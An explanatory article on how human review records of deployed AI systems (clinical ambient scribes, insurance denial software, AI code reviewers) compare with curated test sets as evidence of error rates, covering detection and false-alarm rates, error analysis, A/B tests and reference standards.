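# Human review of deployed AI systems as a source of evaluation data

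## How human review of a running AI system becomes data on its errors

Human review of a deployed AI system means people checking its output while it is in real use. For example, a doctor reads and signs a note that software drafted from a consultation, a fraud analyst rechecks a payment the software could not classify with confidence, or a patient appeals against an insurer's refusal. Most of these checks leave an entry in a database, such as an approval, an edit, a rating or an appeal decision. Together these entries make up the review record, which organisations often treat as a measure of how often the AI is wrong. The main alternative is a curated test set, a fixed collection of cases assembled to score systems, for which someone has independently settled the right answers.

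How well a review record can measure a system's errors depends on how the record is produced, which varies considerably between kinds of review.

### What each kind of review stores

In the simplest arrangement, a person must approve each output before it is released. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires this for ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note. Users must review and approve any output before anyone acts on it. The stored record is usually just an approval with a name and a time. Unless the software also logs how long the reviewer spent reading, the record doesn't show whether they checked the note for five minutes or two seconds.

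Where volumes are too large for that, people may review only the doubtful cases. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, describe a common design. The classifier gives each case a probability *p* that it belongs to some class, such as fraudulent payments, and the operator sets a lower and an upper threshold. The system answers no by itself below the lower threshold and yes above the upper one, and a person decides the cases in between. If the aim is to get as many cases right as possible, and the probabilities are accurate, the gain from reviewing a case is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. When reviewer time is limited, reviewing the cases with *p* nearest 0.5 therefore helps most. The database then holds human verdicts for the middle band and only machine scores for everything else, so the reviewed cases are not a random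 sample of the system's work. Muric and Minton also assume that the reviewer is never wrong, which makes every stored verdict the right answer. This assumes away most of the difficulty of interpreting review records.

Editing gives richer data because the system keeps both the original draft and the person's edited version, so anyone with access can later work out what changed.

Retrospective audits review AI outputs that are already in use. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. The most common method was to compare the AI's result on old scans with the radiologist's written report, using the report as the correct answer. One participant's colleagues added a structured code to each chest X-ray report to make the comparison easier. Elsewhere, radiologists saved odd cases to a folder in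 the image archive or scanned a QR code to reach a feedback form. Where the AI measured anatomy, such as the outline of the heart, staff corrected the measurements and took the corrections to a governance meeting. Ten of the 16 were not monitoring AI at the time, many because their projects were still in early validation. An "audit" can therefore mean comparing every scan in a period or collecting cases that somebody found interesting, but only the full comparison provides the total number of cases needed to calculate an error rate.

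Ratings take less effort to give, but they overrepresent errors. Rork App generates mobile apps from written requests. *Evaluating AI Agents at Production Scale*, by its engineer Kryzhanouski (2025), reports that users pressed dislike when something broke but rarely pressed like when everything worked. The company also logged reverts, where a user discards a generated version and returns to an earlier one. A revert takes the user time, so it is a stronger signal than a click, but many users put up with mediocre results and others reverted over small cosmetic flaws. One radiologist whom Chow and colleagues interviewed made a similar complaint about an agree/disagree button on the reading screen, saying "that's not monitoring, that's alert reporting" because people click on errors more than on normal results.

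Appeals differ from all of these because the reviewer acts only after an affected person objects. The organisation stores the original decision for everyone, but it has a record of an appeal and its outcome only for those who appealed.

### A clinical note, from speech to stored verdict

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) traces how an ambient scribe turns a doctor and patient's conversation about epilepsy medication into a draft note. A microphone picks up the conversation, and the device converts the sound into numbers. Speech-recognition software turns the numbers into a transcript and tries to assign each stretch of talk to a speaker. A language model then rewrites the transcript as a draft note in the required format. Each stage works only from the output of the one before, so early mistakes carry into later stages. If the software assigns the doctor's question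 to the patient, the draft may report a symptom that the patient never mentioned. The scribe also misses anything not said aloud, such as a gesture towards a sore arm.

The doctor then inserts the drafted sections that seem useful, edits them and signs. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared drafts with signed notes at the University of California, Irvine. An algorithm aligned each pair word by word and listed every insertion, deletion and replacement. The researchers grouped these changes into edit units, each the smallest run of sentences that contained a whole change, and eight coders labelled the units by content. They obtained 1,804 word-level changes and 713 edit units from 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Tests, procedures and orders appeared in 40.0% of the units, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses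 in 25.9%; some units had several labels.

One example in Guo and colleagues' coding scheme concerns the epilepsy drug Keppra. The software's draft had the patient taking "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed this to 500 mg twice a day. This may well be an AI error, but possibly the patient said "one pump" and the doctor took the dose from the chart. In that case, the software transcribed faithfully and the doctor added information it could not have had. Guo and colleagues could not tell which happened because they had no audio, and they did not check whether either version was clinically correct.

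The right answer is therefore missing from the record, and the evidence needed to establish it may be deleted. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows organisations to delete the recording and transcript once a clinician has signed off the summary, unless they need them longer to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. Its sample script for clinicians tells patients that the recording will be deleted once the notes have been checked. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* points out that vendors also differ in how they keep audio, transcripts and notes. Deletion protects patients' privacy, but it also means nobody can later establish whether an approved note matched what people said during the consultation.

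The record also doesn't show what the doctor looked at. Guo and colleagues worked without any data from the user interface, so the doctor could have carefully checked, skimmed or never reached a sentence that was left unchanged. This matters most for omissions, because nothing in the draft's text points to a missing fact. Kuhn cites a simulated evaluation of five scribe products in which omissions made up roughly three-quarters of all errors. If the doctor overlooks an omission, the fact is missing from both the draft and the signed note, so comparing them shows no edit.

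A database of edits also doesn't include the reason for each change. The same research group asked 30 clinicians why they edit, in *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Seventeen talked about protecting the accuracy of the medical record, while 25 talked about specialty-specific detail, 25 about billing, legal and evidentiary needs, and 26 about professional style and quicker reading. One clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling the disease out, as legal protection in case the patient turned out to have it. The database can list both that change and the Keppra change as replacements.

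Some verdicts never reach the dataset. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) draws on 98,331 pairs of drafts and final sections from the same health system, but excludes any pair whose final text was empty. A draft so poor that the clinician deleted all of it would therefore be left out, even though deleting it is a very clear verdict. The 200 notes in the content analysis all contain at least one edit because the researchers sampled them that way, so they show what edits look like but not what share of drafts needed one.

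### An insurance denial

Insurance decisions tend to leave less of a record. In a class action against the American insurer UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs object to nH Predict, software that estimates how much care a patient will need and when they can be discharged. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the insurer used an AI model with a "90% error rate" to override treating physicians, knowing that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. These are allegations, not court findings, but the 90% figure shows how a review record can be turned into an error rate. *The AIgorithm That Said No*, an article from the American Council on Science and Health, explains that the figure is the share of appeals that ended in a reversal, either inside the company or before a federal administrative law judge, so it excludes denials that nobody contested.

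It is also unclear whether a reversal counts against the software or against a person's decision. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* quotes a company statement that medical directors, not AI, make the coverage decisions. If so, an appeal tests a person's decision, which the software may or may not have shaped. Evaluators cannot separate the software's errors from the person's using the appeal file unless the insurer stored the software's estimate with the decision. The plaintiffs claim that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the software's projections. A low rate of staff overrides would then be very weak evidence that the projections were good.

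An error rate estimated from appeals depends heavily on whether the overturned denials are divided by the appeals or by all denials. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, has published figures on insurers' decisions in general, with or without AI. Its *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that 11.5% of denials in these private Medicare plans were appealed in 2024, and that 80.7% of the appeals overturned the denial at least in part. The overturned denials therefore make up about four in five of those appealed, but only about 9% of all denials. The error rate could lie anywhere between the two figures, or outside them if some reversals rest on papers that the insurer had not seen the first time. The share of appeals that succeed also differs between programmes. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into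 Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* puts it at 67% for Medicare Advantage in newer data and at 47% for Medicaid managed care.

### The two-by-two table

Turning verdicts into error rates requires a reference label for each output, which is the answer that counts as correct. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes where these labels come from. Some come from recorded events. For example, an American surgical risk calculator, built on data from 1,414,006 patients, predicts deaths and complications, and hospitals recorded which patients died or had complications. Other labels have to come from experts. Researchers tested a model that reads retinal photographs against the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists. Free text is harder to label because no single paragraph is the correct one. Clinicians have to check each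 output against the evidence behind it and decide whether the text is accurate, includes everything important and could not cause harm.

A reference label marks each output as correct or wrong, and a reviewer either accepts the output or overrides it, which means rejecting or replacing it. Every output therefore falls into one of four categories. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong, and reviewers see all 10,000. They override 40% of the wrong outputs and 1% of the correct ones.

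| | Reviewer overrides | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI output wrong | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| AI output correct | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |
| Total | 295 | 9,705 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, also called sensitivity, is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers mark as wrong (200 out of 500, or 40%). The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that they mark as wrong (95 out of 9,500, or 1%). Medical papers usually give its complement, specificity, which is 99% here. The override rate is the share of all reviewed outputs that reviewers reject (295 out of 10,000, or 2.95%), while the true error rate is 5%. Of the 295 overrides, 200 (68%) were of real AI errors.

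An ordinary review record contains only the bottom row. The organisation knows that its reviewers overrode 295 outputs and approved 9,705, but without reference labels it cannot tell how many in each group were right or wrong. A curated test set supplies the right-hand column for its own cases. Because its labels exist beforehand, one can count the system's wrong answers whether or not a reviewer noticed them.

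Write *e* for the true error rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. Then

override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

which here gives 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0295. The organisation observes the left-hand side and there are three unknowns on the right. An override rate of 2.95% would also arise if 2.95% of outputs were wrong and the reviewers were perfect, or if about 10.3% were wrong and the reviewers caught only a fifth of them, with the same 1% of false alarms. Trends are no safer. If tired reviewers go from catching 40% of errors to catching 20%, the override rate drops from 2.95% to 1.95%, and a dashboard would show an improving system when nothing about the AI had changed.

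Reviewers' overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well they catch errors. In the example, they reach the correct verdict on 9,605 outputs, or 96%, but still miss most of the errors. Approving everything unread would score 95%. Abou Mrad and colleagues make the same point about automated judges, AI models that grade another system's output against stated criteria. In their constructed example, a judge agrees with clinicians on 90 of 100 notes. In the other 10, it passes five unsafe notes and fails five safe ones. With the same 90% agreement, the judge's detection rate is 90% if 50 of the 100 notes are unsafe, but zero if only five are.

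### Stopping a bad output and measuring the system

Human review can serve as a safeguard, stopping bad outputs before they do harm, or as a measurement of how often the system produces them. The same reviewers often do both jobs at once, but they can do one well and the other poorly.

The review in the example is a useful safeguard because it holds back 200 wrong outputs and lowers the error rate among released outputs from 5% to about 3.1%. Real safeguards can do far better. *For the record*, a literature review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. That is strong evidence for having reviewers, but someone had to count the errors before and after review to get those percentages, which a log of sign-offs would not have provided.

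A good safeguard can give a worse estimate of the error rate than a mediocre one. If reviewers override at the slightest doubt, they might catch 95% of the 500 wrong outputs but also reject 10% of the correct ones. Only 25 errors would get through, which is an excellent result if an override takes no more than a minute of retyping. But the override rate would be 14.25%, nearly three times the true error rate, and two-thirds of the overridden outputs would be correct.

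A review can also measure errors well but do little to prevent harm from them. Suppose an auditor picks 500 of the 10,000 outputs at random a month after release, and experts label each one from the original evidence without seeing any earlier verdict. They should find around 25 errors, which puts the error rate at about 5%, plus or minus two percentage points. This is a better measurement than anything in the override log, but it is nearly worthless as a safeguard because the outputs have already been in use for a month and about 475 other errors are outside the sample.

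Review as a safeguard requires a quick decision while there is still time to act, whereas review as measurement requires reference labels, preserved evidence, and someone to check outputs that raised no suspicion. NHS England in effect treats these as separate tasks. Clinicians approve each output before use, while the organisation continually audits the documentation and collects and analyses monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

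There are broadly three competing positions on what to do about this. One is to trust the review record, since it comes from the cases, users and conditions that the system meets in use. Another is to trust a curated test set, where the error count does not depend on whether a busy person noticed the errors. A third is to combine the two, keeping the everyday verdicts but checking them against careful, independent labels. Abou Mrad and colleagues lean towards the third for automated judges, and want clinicians to review a random sample of the cases that the judge did not flag, without knowing its verdict.

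## The case for judging a system by its review record

Most people who argue for the review record build or run AI products. They point out that someone has to imagine or collect a test set's cases ahead of time, whereas users supply the cases in a review record by doing their work. The reviewers also know the codebase, the patient or the customer, and they would be checking the output anyway. Kryzhanouski, the Rork App engineer, calls user actions the "most honest signal". Zhao's company, Cursor, sells an AI tool that looks for bugs in code. In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Zhao describes each of the tool's reviews as "a natural experiment" in which the developer either acts on the report or doesn't.

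### A code reviewer judged by what programmers did next

Programmers who want to change shared software submit a pull request, a set of proposed edits that colleagues check before adding it to the main code. AI tools now comment on these requests too. A programmer who reads an AI comment is reviewing the AI's output, and their verdict shows up in the next version of the code.

OpenAI trained a code review tool as part of its Codex coding models and runs it on every pull request inside the company. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the tool's comments. By October 2025 the tool was also reviewing more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day, and over 80% of the reactions people left on its comments were positive.

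Whether a comment deserves a programmer's attention depends on more than whether it is true. Trębacz and colleagues want comments that maximise

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

Here P(correct) is the chance that the comment is right, C_saved is the loss it would spare the programmer, C_verification is the effort of checking it, and C_false alarm is the damage from a wrong one. Suppose checking takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes ten more. A comment with a 50% chance of catching a bug that would waste an hour saves 20 minutes on average (30 − 5 − 5). A comment on a typo, where the fix saves one minute, loses about four and a half minutes on average, even if it is 95% certain to be right. A benchmark that only marks comments as true or false would rank the typo comment higher. A programmer who fixes the bug and ignores the typo ranks the two comments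 correctly, which is a good reason to count which comments programmers act on.

OpenAI also tested the tool offline, and the limits of one test explain much of the enthusiasm for deployment. The researchers collected comments from an earlier version that people had confirmed as real problems, then measured how many of these problems the new version found with different computing budgets. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to generate the code, it found a large share of the serious ones. But the test set included only problems people had already identified, so, as Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge, it could not score new findings without further human input. Suppose the list has 100 bugs, and a new model finds 80 of them plus 15 things that aren't on the list. It scores 80% whether those 15 are serious bugs or made up. In deployment, programmers would check whether those 15 comments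 described real bugs.

Trębacz and colleagues write that deployment provides "outcome signals that offline grading simply cannot". It also tested their research assumptions on code unlike the code they had worked with in the lab. Internal use exposed inconsistencies in evaluation datasets they had trusted, so a review record can help correct a test set as well as a model.

The same underlying model writes code and reviews it, so OpenAI also used the review record to check whether the reviewer was more lenient with the model's own code. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely, and 46% of those comments led to a code change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written requests. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the tool "remains similarly effective", but acknowledge "distribution bias", since Codex and human programmers may be getting different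 kinds of work. The comparison would probably reveal a collapse in the reviewer's performance on Codex's code, but it can't explain a seven-point gap, which might come from weaker comments, different bugs, or people caring less about polishing code that they had delegated.

Kaplan's *Building a better Bugbot* describes how a similar measure changed development at Cursor. At first, engineers tried different versions of the tool and kept whichever seemed to raise fewer false alarms. The company then defined a resolution rate, the share of reported bugs that the programmer had fixed by the time the code was merged. An AI model decides whether each bug was fixed, and when Cursor checked its decisions with the programmers, nearly all were correct. Over 40 major experiments, the rate rose from 52% to more than 70%. The team was surprised to find that many of the changes it tried made things worse.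 A tool could raise its resolution rate by reporting only the likeliest bugs, so it matters that the number of bugs reported per run also rose, from 0.4 to 0.7. Together, these figures imply that fixed bugs per pull request rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. Cursor has a product to sell, but this is still a good example of a review record guiding engineering decisions. Even so, the company also used a curated benchmark of real code changes with human-labelled bugs.

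### Finding failures that nobody had listed

The strongest argument for the review record is that it can reveal unknown kinds of failure. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists this first among the advantages of user feedback: "Surfaces problems you didn't anticipate". Someone has to read what the system did to find these problems, because an approve button gives reviewers no way to describe a new kind of mistake.

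Husain and Shankar call this method error analysis in *AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of teaching more than 5,000 engineers and product managers. Someone who knows the field reads a varied set of roughly 100 traces, which are complete session logs that include the user's messages, the system's replies, and any documents or tools it used. The reviewer writes free-form notes on whatever looks wrong, which qualitative researchers call open coding. If one mistake leads to others, the reviewer concentrates on the first. The notes also cover problems the model didn't cause, such as when a support assistant tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link because it had no access to one.

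The next step, axial coding, is to group the notes into failure types and count how many fall into each. The reader keeps reviewing traces until new ones stop adding types or changing the existing ones, a point called saturation. An AI model can help group the notes and search for similar cases, but Husain and Shankar want a person to annotate at least the first 30 traces alone. A model's early suggestions can bias the reader, who may then miss failures that only someone familiar with the product would recognise.

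Some evaluators advise against writing a detailed scoring guide before reading any examples, because reviewers can get so absorbed in checking each item that they overlook everything else. People's standards also change as they read, which evaluators call criteria drift. In *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, Husain (2025) recalls working with Phillip Carter of Honeycomb on an AI tool that wrote database queries. Reading the model's reasoning made Carter realise that he had been judging some edge cases inconsistently. Criteria drift is a problem for curated test sets because their makers may have to settle the right answers before they have seen much of what the system produces.

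Husain's main example is Nurture Boss, a company with an AI assistant for the apartment-rental industry. Its team built a simple page for reading and annotating conversations. After dozens of conversations, they found that the assistant failed 66% of the time when people asked for something like a tour "two weeks from now". The team wrote tests for this kind of request, and the success rate went from 33% to 95%. Awkward conversation flow, not recognising when to hand over to a person, and rescheduling accounted for over 60% of all the problems. Husain and Shankar advise writing tests for errors found in review rather than imagined ones. A team that had started from stock categories such as "hallucination" or "toxicity" would have had little reason to test relative dates.

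A review record can show how a system fails even when the review process is flawed, because one clear transcript is enough to prove that a failure happens. The proof holds whether the transcript came from an angry customer or a random sample, and however many similar cases reviewers missed. Biased selection and inattentive reviewers can make an estimated failure rate badly wrong, but they only slow down the discovery of failures.

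Random samples can easily miss rare failures. If a failure affects a share *r* of sessions, the chance that a random batch of *n* traces contains at least one example is 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*. With 100 traces, that is over 99% for a failure in one session out of 20, 63% for one in 100, and under 10% for one in 1,000. A reviewer can therefore reach saturation while a rare and dangerous failure remains undetected. Husain and Shankar recommend searching for signs of these failures, such as repeated attempts, unusually long sessions or a known input pattern. They still want some random traces in every batch, since targeted searches favour the kinds of problems reviewers already know about.

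### What clinicians change and what radiologists compare

Medical review records show how much a reviewer's knowledge of the context can add. Guo and colleagues compared 200 AI-drafted notes with the signed versions and found no new categories of edit after about 70 notes. Many of the edits came from knowledge of a specialty. A hand surgeon replaced general remarks about symptoms with measurements for individual fingers. Other edits made the draft's claims sound less certain. One clinician changed "no retinal or optic nerve disease" to "no obvious" disease. After a negative test, another replaced a stated diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory muscle and skin disease, with a suspected drug eruption. The researchers identified five broad types of edit, and all five appeared in notes from both vendors' products, which suggests that the problems aren't peculiar to one company's software.

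Real consultations also go wrong in ways that are hard to script. Clinicians who spoke to Guo and colleagues described a draft that attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. In another case, a nurse came in about a different patient's chemotherapy order, and the software included that conversation in the note. A test consultation with one doctor and one patient could not have produced either error.

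These comparisons can show developers where to look for problems, but the amount of editing is a poor measure of the software's quality. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* covers a pilot with 7,545 AI-created notes. The vendor reported how much of the draft survived for 960 of them. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, and the median was 8.3% in family practice and 34.4% in otolaryngology (ear, nose and throat medicine). The software may well be worse at some specialties, but it is unlikely to be 36 times worse for one doctor than for another. Much of the variation probably comes from the doctors, who edit to suit their personal style as well as to correct mistakes.

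In radiology, the review record is useful because it shows how a system performs at the hospital using it. Chow and colleagues note that AI performance can deteriorate when a hospital changes its scanners or scanning protocol, or when the mix of diseases shifts, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic. A test set from another hospital would not reveal this deterioration. The most common check among the radiologists they interviewed was to compare AI results with radiology reports, which requires no new test set because radiologists write the reports anyway.

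This means the reference answers take little extra work to produce, but someone still has to compare them with the AI's output. The interviewees' most common complaint was a lack of time and resources, and one had done the work voluntarily, without pay or recognised hours. Chow and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents were not comparing the AI's diagnostic accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis. One American radiologist used language-processing software to extract diagnoses from the reports and list the disagreements for people to check. Others were sceptical because the extraction software also makes mistakes, so a disagreement could come from either program. The claim that review data takes little extra work to collect is much more accurate for programming, where the code repository stores every change automatically.

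### Estimating how common errors are

The claim that a review record shows how often a system fails is much weaker. Published figures vary enormously even for code review, which ought to be a favourable case. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,713 comments by three AI agents on 341 Python projects. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) compares four earlier tools with human reviewers.

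| Source | What counts as acceptance | Share of comments accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changes the code in response | Codex 52.7% |
| Zhao | An AI judge finds that the author addressed the comment before merging | Codex 45%, GitHub Copilot 47%, Cursor's Bugbot 78% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | A person marks the discussion as resolved or says that the problem is fixed | 71% for Copilot, Cursor and Codex together |
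| *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* | An AI model finds that later changes address the comment | 0.9–19.2% for AI tools, 60% for people |

Some of the variation must reflect real differences between products, and the tools in the last row are older. The definitions and the projects also differ. A programmer can mark a discussion as resolved without changing any code. Zhao's figures cover only public repositories, whereas Trębacz and colleagues give theirs in a description of OpenAI's own engineering work. Convenience seems to matter too. Cynthia and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether people resolved a comment was the presence of a ready-made code suggestion.

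The comments that nobody acted on are no easier to interpret. When Cursor launched Bugbot, developers fixed 52% of the bugs it reported, and Zhao takes this to mean that "the rest were false positives". But Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments and found that deliberate design choices, as well as incorrect suggestions, were among the most common explanations. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments had received any reply, so more than nine in ten have no stated reason.

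All of these percentages also leave out the bugs that the AI never mentioned. Human reviewers catch some of them, and Bugbot learns from their comments. Others emerge later, when someone has to repair merged code. Trębacz and colleagues report seeing fewer such repairs but give no figures. Anthropic's guide lists "ground truth on how agents actually perform" as an advantage of monitoring a live system, and a lack of "ground truth for grading" as a disadvantage. Both points are fair, since the events are real but come without reference labels.

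A review record is more useful for comparing two versions of a system than for scoring one. Suppose a company assigns users at random to an old or a new version, an arrangement known as an A/B test. The true error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂, and reviewers have the same detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f* for both. Subtracting one override rate from the other gives

difference in override rates = (*e*₁ − *e*₂) × (*d* − *f*)

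As long as reviewers reject wrong outputs more often than correct ones, the version with fewer overrides is the better one, but the drop in overrides will understate the improvement. If reviewers reject 40% of wrong outputs and 1% of correct ones, a fall in the true error rate from 5% to 4% lowers the override rate by only 0.39 percentage points.

The comparison fails if the new version changes how people review, for example because its more fluent output makes mistakes harder to notice. The same problem affects comparisons between AI and human reviewers. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), an analysis of 278,790 conversations in 300 open-source projects, found that programmers adopted suggestions from people more often than suggestions from AI agents. The human suggestions may have been better, but programmers may also take a colleague's comment more seriously than a bot's.

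## The case for judging a system by a curated test set

A curated test set avoids this problem because someone decides the right answers before any version of the system runs. A more fluent model or a tired reviewer can't change those answers. Every version faces the same cases, so a score can't improve just because a week's traffic was easier. The makers also choose the cases, so they can report what the set covers, such as how many patients are over 75 or which cameras took the photographs.

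Medicine has long tested human readers in this way. In Britain, the PERFORMS scheme assesses how well people read mammograms, using test sets with a higher proportion of cancers than routine screening. Radiology Business reports that researchers gave 120 of these examinations to an AI system and compared it with 552 human readers. With its threshold set to match the average reader, the AI had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 77%, compared with 90% and 76% for the human readers. A review record couldn't supply this comparison, since 552 people never read the same 120 examinations in ordinary work.

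However, the labels have to be independent of the system. Joslyn, Faulkner and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, criticise a study of software that reads pet X-rays for counting the AI's opinion as one of the votes when it took the majority opinion on each finding as the right answer. Each case had fewer than six radiologists on average, so the AI's vote could easily have affected the result. A subtler problem arises when the people setting the labels have seen the AI's findings, as in *Diagnostic performance of commercial AI systems versus participating radiologists*.

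### Building the set

The makers of a curated test set first decide which cases it should represent, then draw a sample from them. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, tested the retinal model mentioned earlier, which looks for eye damage caused by diabetes. Their main test set was a random sample of 9,963 photographs that the screening organisation EyePACS had collected in routine care. It included none of the EyePACS images used in development. Random sampling preserved the usual mix of patients, so only 7.8% of the gradable images showed disease serious enough for referral. A second set of 1,748 images came from three French hospitals.

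Next, the makers write down what counts as a right answer. Gulshan and colleagues used a five-step severity scale and also counted an eye as referable if it had hard exudates, a kind of deposit, within a set distance of the macula, the centre of the retina. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) reported in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* that some of their specialists had been using twice the intended distance, so the group had to reassess every image this might have affected.

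Criteria for free text are harder to write. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that a scoring guide can narrow, as it is developed, towards what people can label reliably. If the guide has no criterion for follow-up instructions, a clinical note can omit the advice to seek emergency care and still get full marks.

Several experts then label each case without seeing the system's answer or each other's. Gulshan and colleagues used eight ophthalmologists for the main retinal set and seven for the French set, choosing those who were most consistent when they graded the same image twice. An image counted as referable if at least half of the graders said it was, so a four-four tie counted as referable. The main set alone took roughly 70,000 judgments. Measured against these labels, the model detected 90.3% of the referable images and cleared 98.1% of the others. At a more sensitive setting, the figures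 were 97.5% and 93.4%.

Voting produces a label but doesn't show why the experts disagreed. Krause and colleagues therefore added adjudication, in which experts discuss disputed cases until they reach a decision. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs separately, then discussed every image they disagreed on. Measured against the final consensus, each specialist had found only 74.4% to 82.1% of the images with at least moderate disease. A majority vote found 88.1%, and discussion found the rest. Dust spots and lens artefacts had looked like tiny aneurysms, some aneurysms had looked like haemorrhages, and the specialists had drawn the boundaries between grades differently. But the same three people produced both the individual grades and the consensus, so these figures can't reveal mistakes that all three shared.

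Better labels also made it easier to see whether a change to the model had helped. Krause and colleagues measured the model's performance with the AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen diseased image above a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is chance). Sharper input images seemed to improve detection of mild or worse disease by only about 1% when they scored the model against majority votes, but against the adjudicated labels the AUC rose from 0.952 to 0.984.

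Sending only the disagreements to a senior expert takes less of the expert's time. In *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study in Liberia, two optometrists graded each image without seeing the AI's result, and a retina specialist decided the cases on which they differed. This leaves uncorrected any mistake that both optometrists made. Abou Mrad and colleagues face the same weakness when comparing automated judges with clinicians, and they recommend also rechecking a random sample of agreements.

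A panel can't resolve some disagreements because they have no right answer. Abou Mrad and colleagues write that experts can check whether a note kept an emergency instruction, but may reasonably differ on whether the note is complete enough. They cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts, but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. The auditor's accuracy therefore depended on whose judgment counted as correct. In such cases, reporting the spread of expert opinion is more honest than forcing a single label.

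Finally, the makers withhold part of the set from developers so that they can't use it to improve the system. Suppose a team tries 50 prompts on 500 cases, and every prompt has a true error rate of 5%. If the prompts make unrelated mistakes, the luckiest one will probably get only about 3% wrong, and the team will think it has found an improvement. Testing that prompt on enough new cases would show that its error rate is still about 5%. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that a withheld set also loses its independence once its results guide revisions, and that rotating the cases doesn't by itself prevent this. They want release decisions to rest on cases withheld from the selection process, or on a plan made in advance that limits what developers learn from repeated tests. The assessors shouldn't know which version produced which answer.

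### Which labels deserve the most trust

A reference standard is by definition the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present (Mermel, 2021, *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*). The available methods vary, but the usual order of preference is a recorded outcome, a definitive test, a panel of experts, and then a single expert.

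Outcomes are the first evidence to use when judging a system that makes predictions, because they are the events it predicts. Bilimoria, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Development and Evaluation of the Universal ACS NSQIP Surgical Risk Calculator*, built the surgical risk calculator mentioned earlier from the records of 1,414,006 patients at 393 hospitals. It uses 21 facts known before an operation to estimate the risk of death and seven other outcomes, such as pneumonia and kidney failure. Trained reviewers at each hospital, whose work the programme audits, recorded what happened over the 30 days after the operation. They used the same definitions everywhere and included complications treated at other hospitals. The reviewers did not need to form an opinion about the calculator to count the 18,909 patients who died.

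Bilimoria and colleagues scored the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Giving every patient the average 1.3% risk of death would score 0.0132, and the calculator scored 0.011. The researchers had built the calculator from these same patients, which could have made its score too optimistic, but they found no important differences when they built it on two years of data and tested it on a third year.

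Outcome data cover only what someone chose to follow up. The American College of Surgeons' *Risk Calculator Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the programme records complications for only 30 days, so a death on day 40 isn't included.

Treatment causes a more serious problem when diagnostic systems are judged by patient outcomes. If an AI correctly warns that a patient may lose their sight and a doctor then treats them successfully, the warning looks like a false alarm. Abramoff, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Utilizing Ophthalmic Images*, also note that outcomes in chronic eye disease can take years to appear. They suggest using a prognostic standard, which is a grade of disease that earlier research has linked to later outcomes. Abramoff has a financial interest in Digital Diagnostics, but the point about treatment holds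 regardless. For diagnosis, a good test done at the time may be a better reference than what eventually happened to the patient.

Definitive tests can also show how much an expert panel misses. Huh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Expert-Determined Reference Standards in Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance*, took 50 chest X-rays from patients whose lung cancer a pathologist had confirmed and 50 from people with normal CT scans. The majority vote of seven chest radiologists identified only about 68% of the cancers. Eight of the 50 tumours weren't visible on the X-ray. Groups of two and three experts who discussed the cases and reached a consensus did no better, finding 62% and 60% respectively. This doesn't contradict Krause and colleagues, who had no definitive test to check their consensus against.

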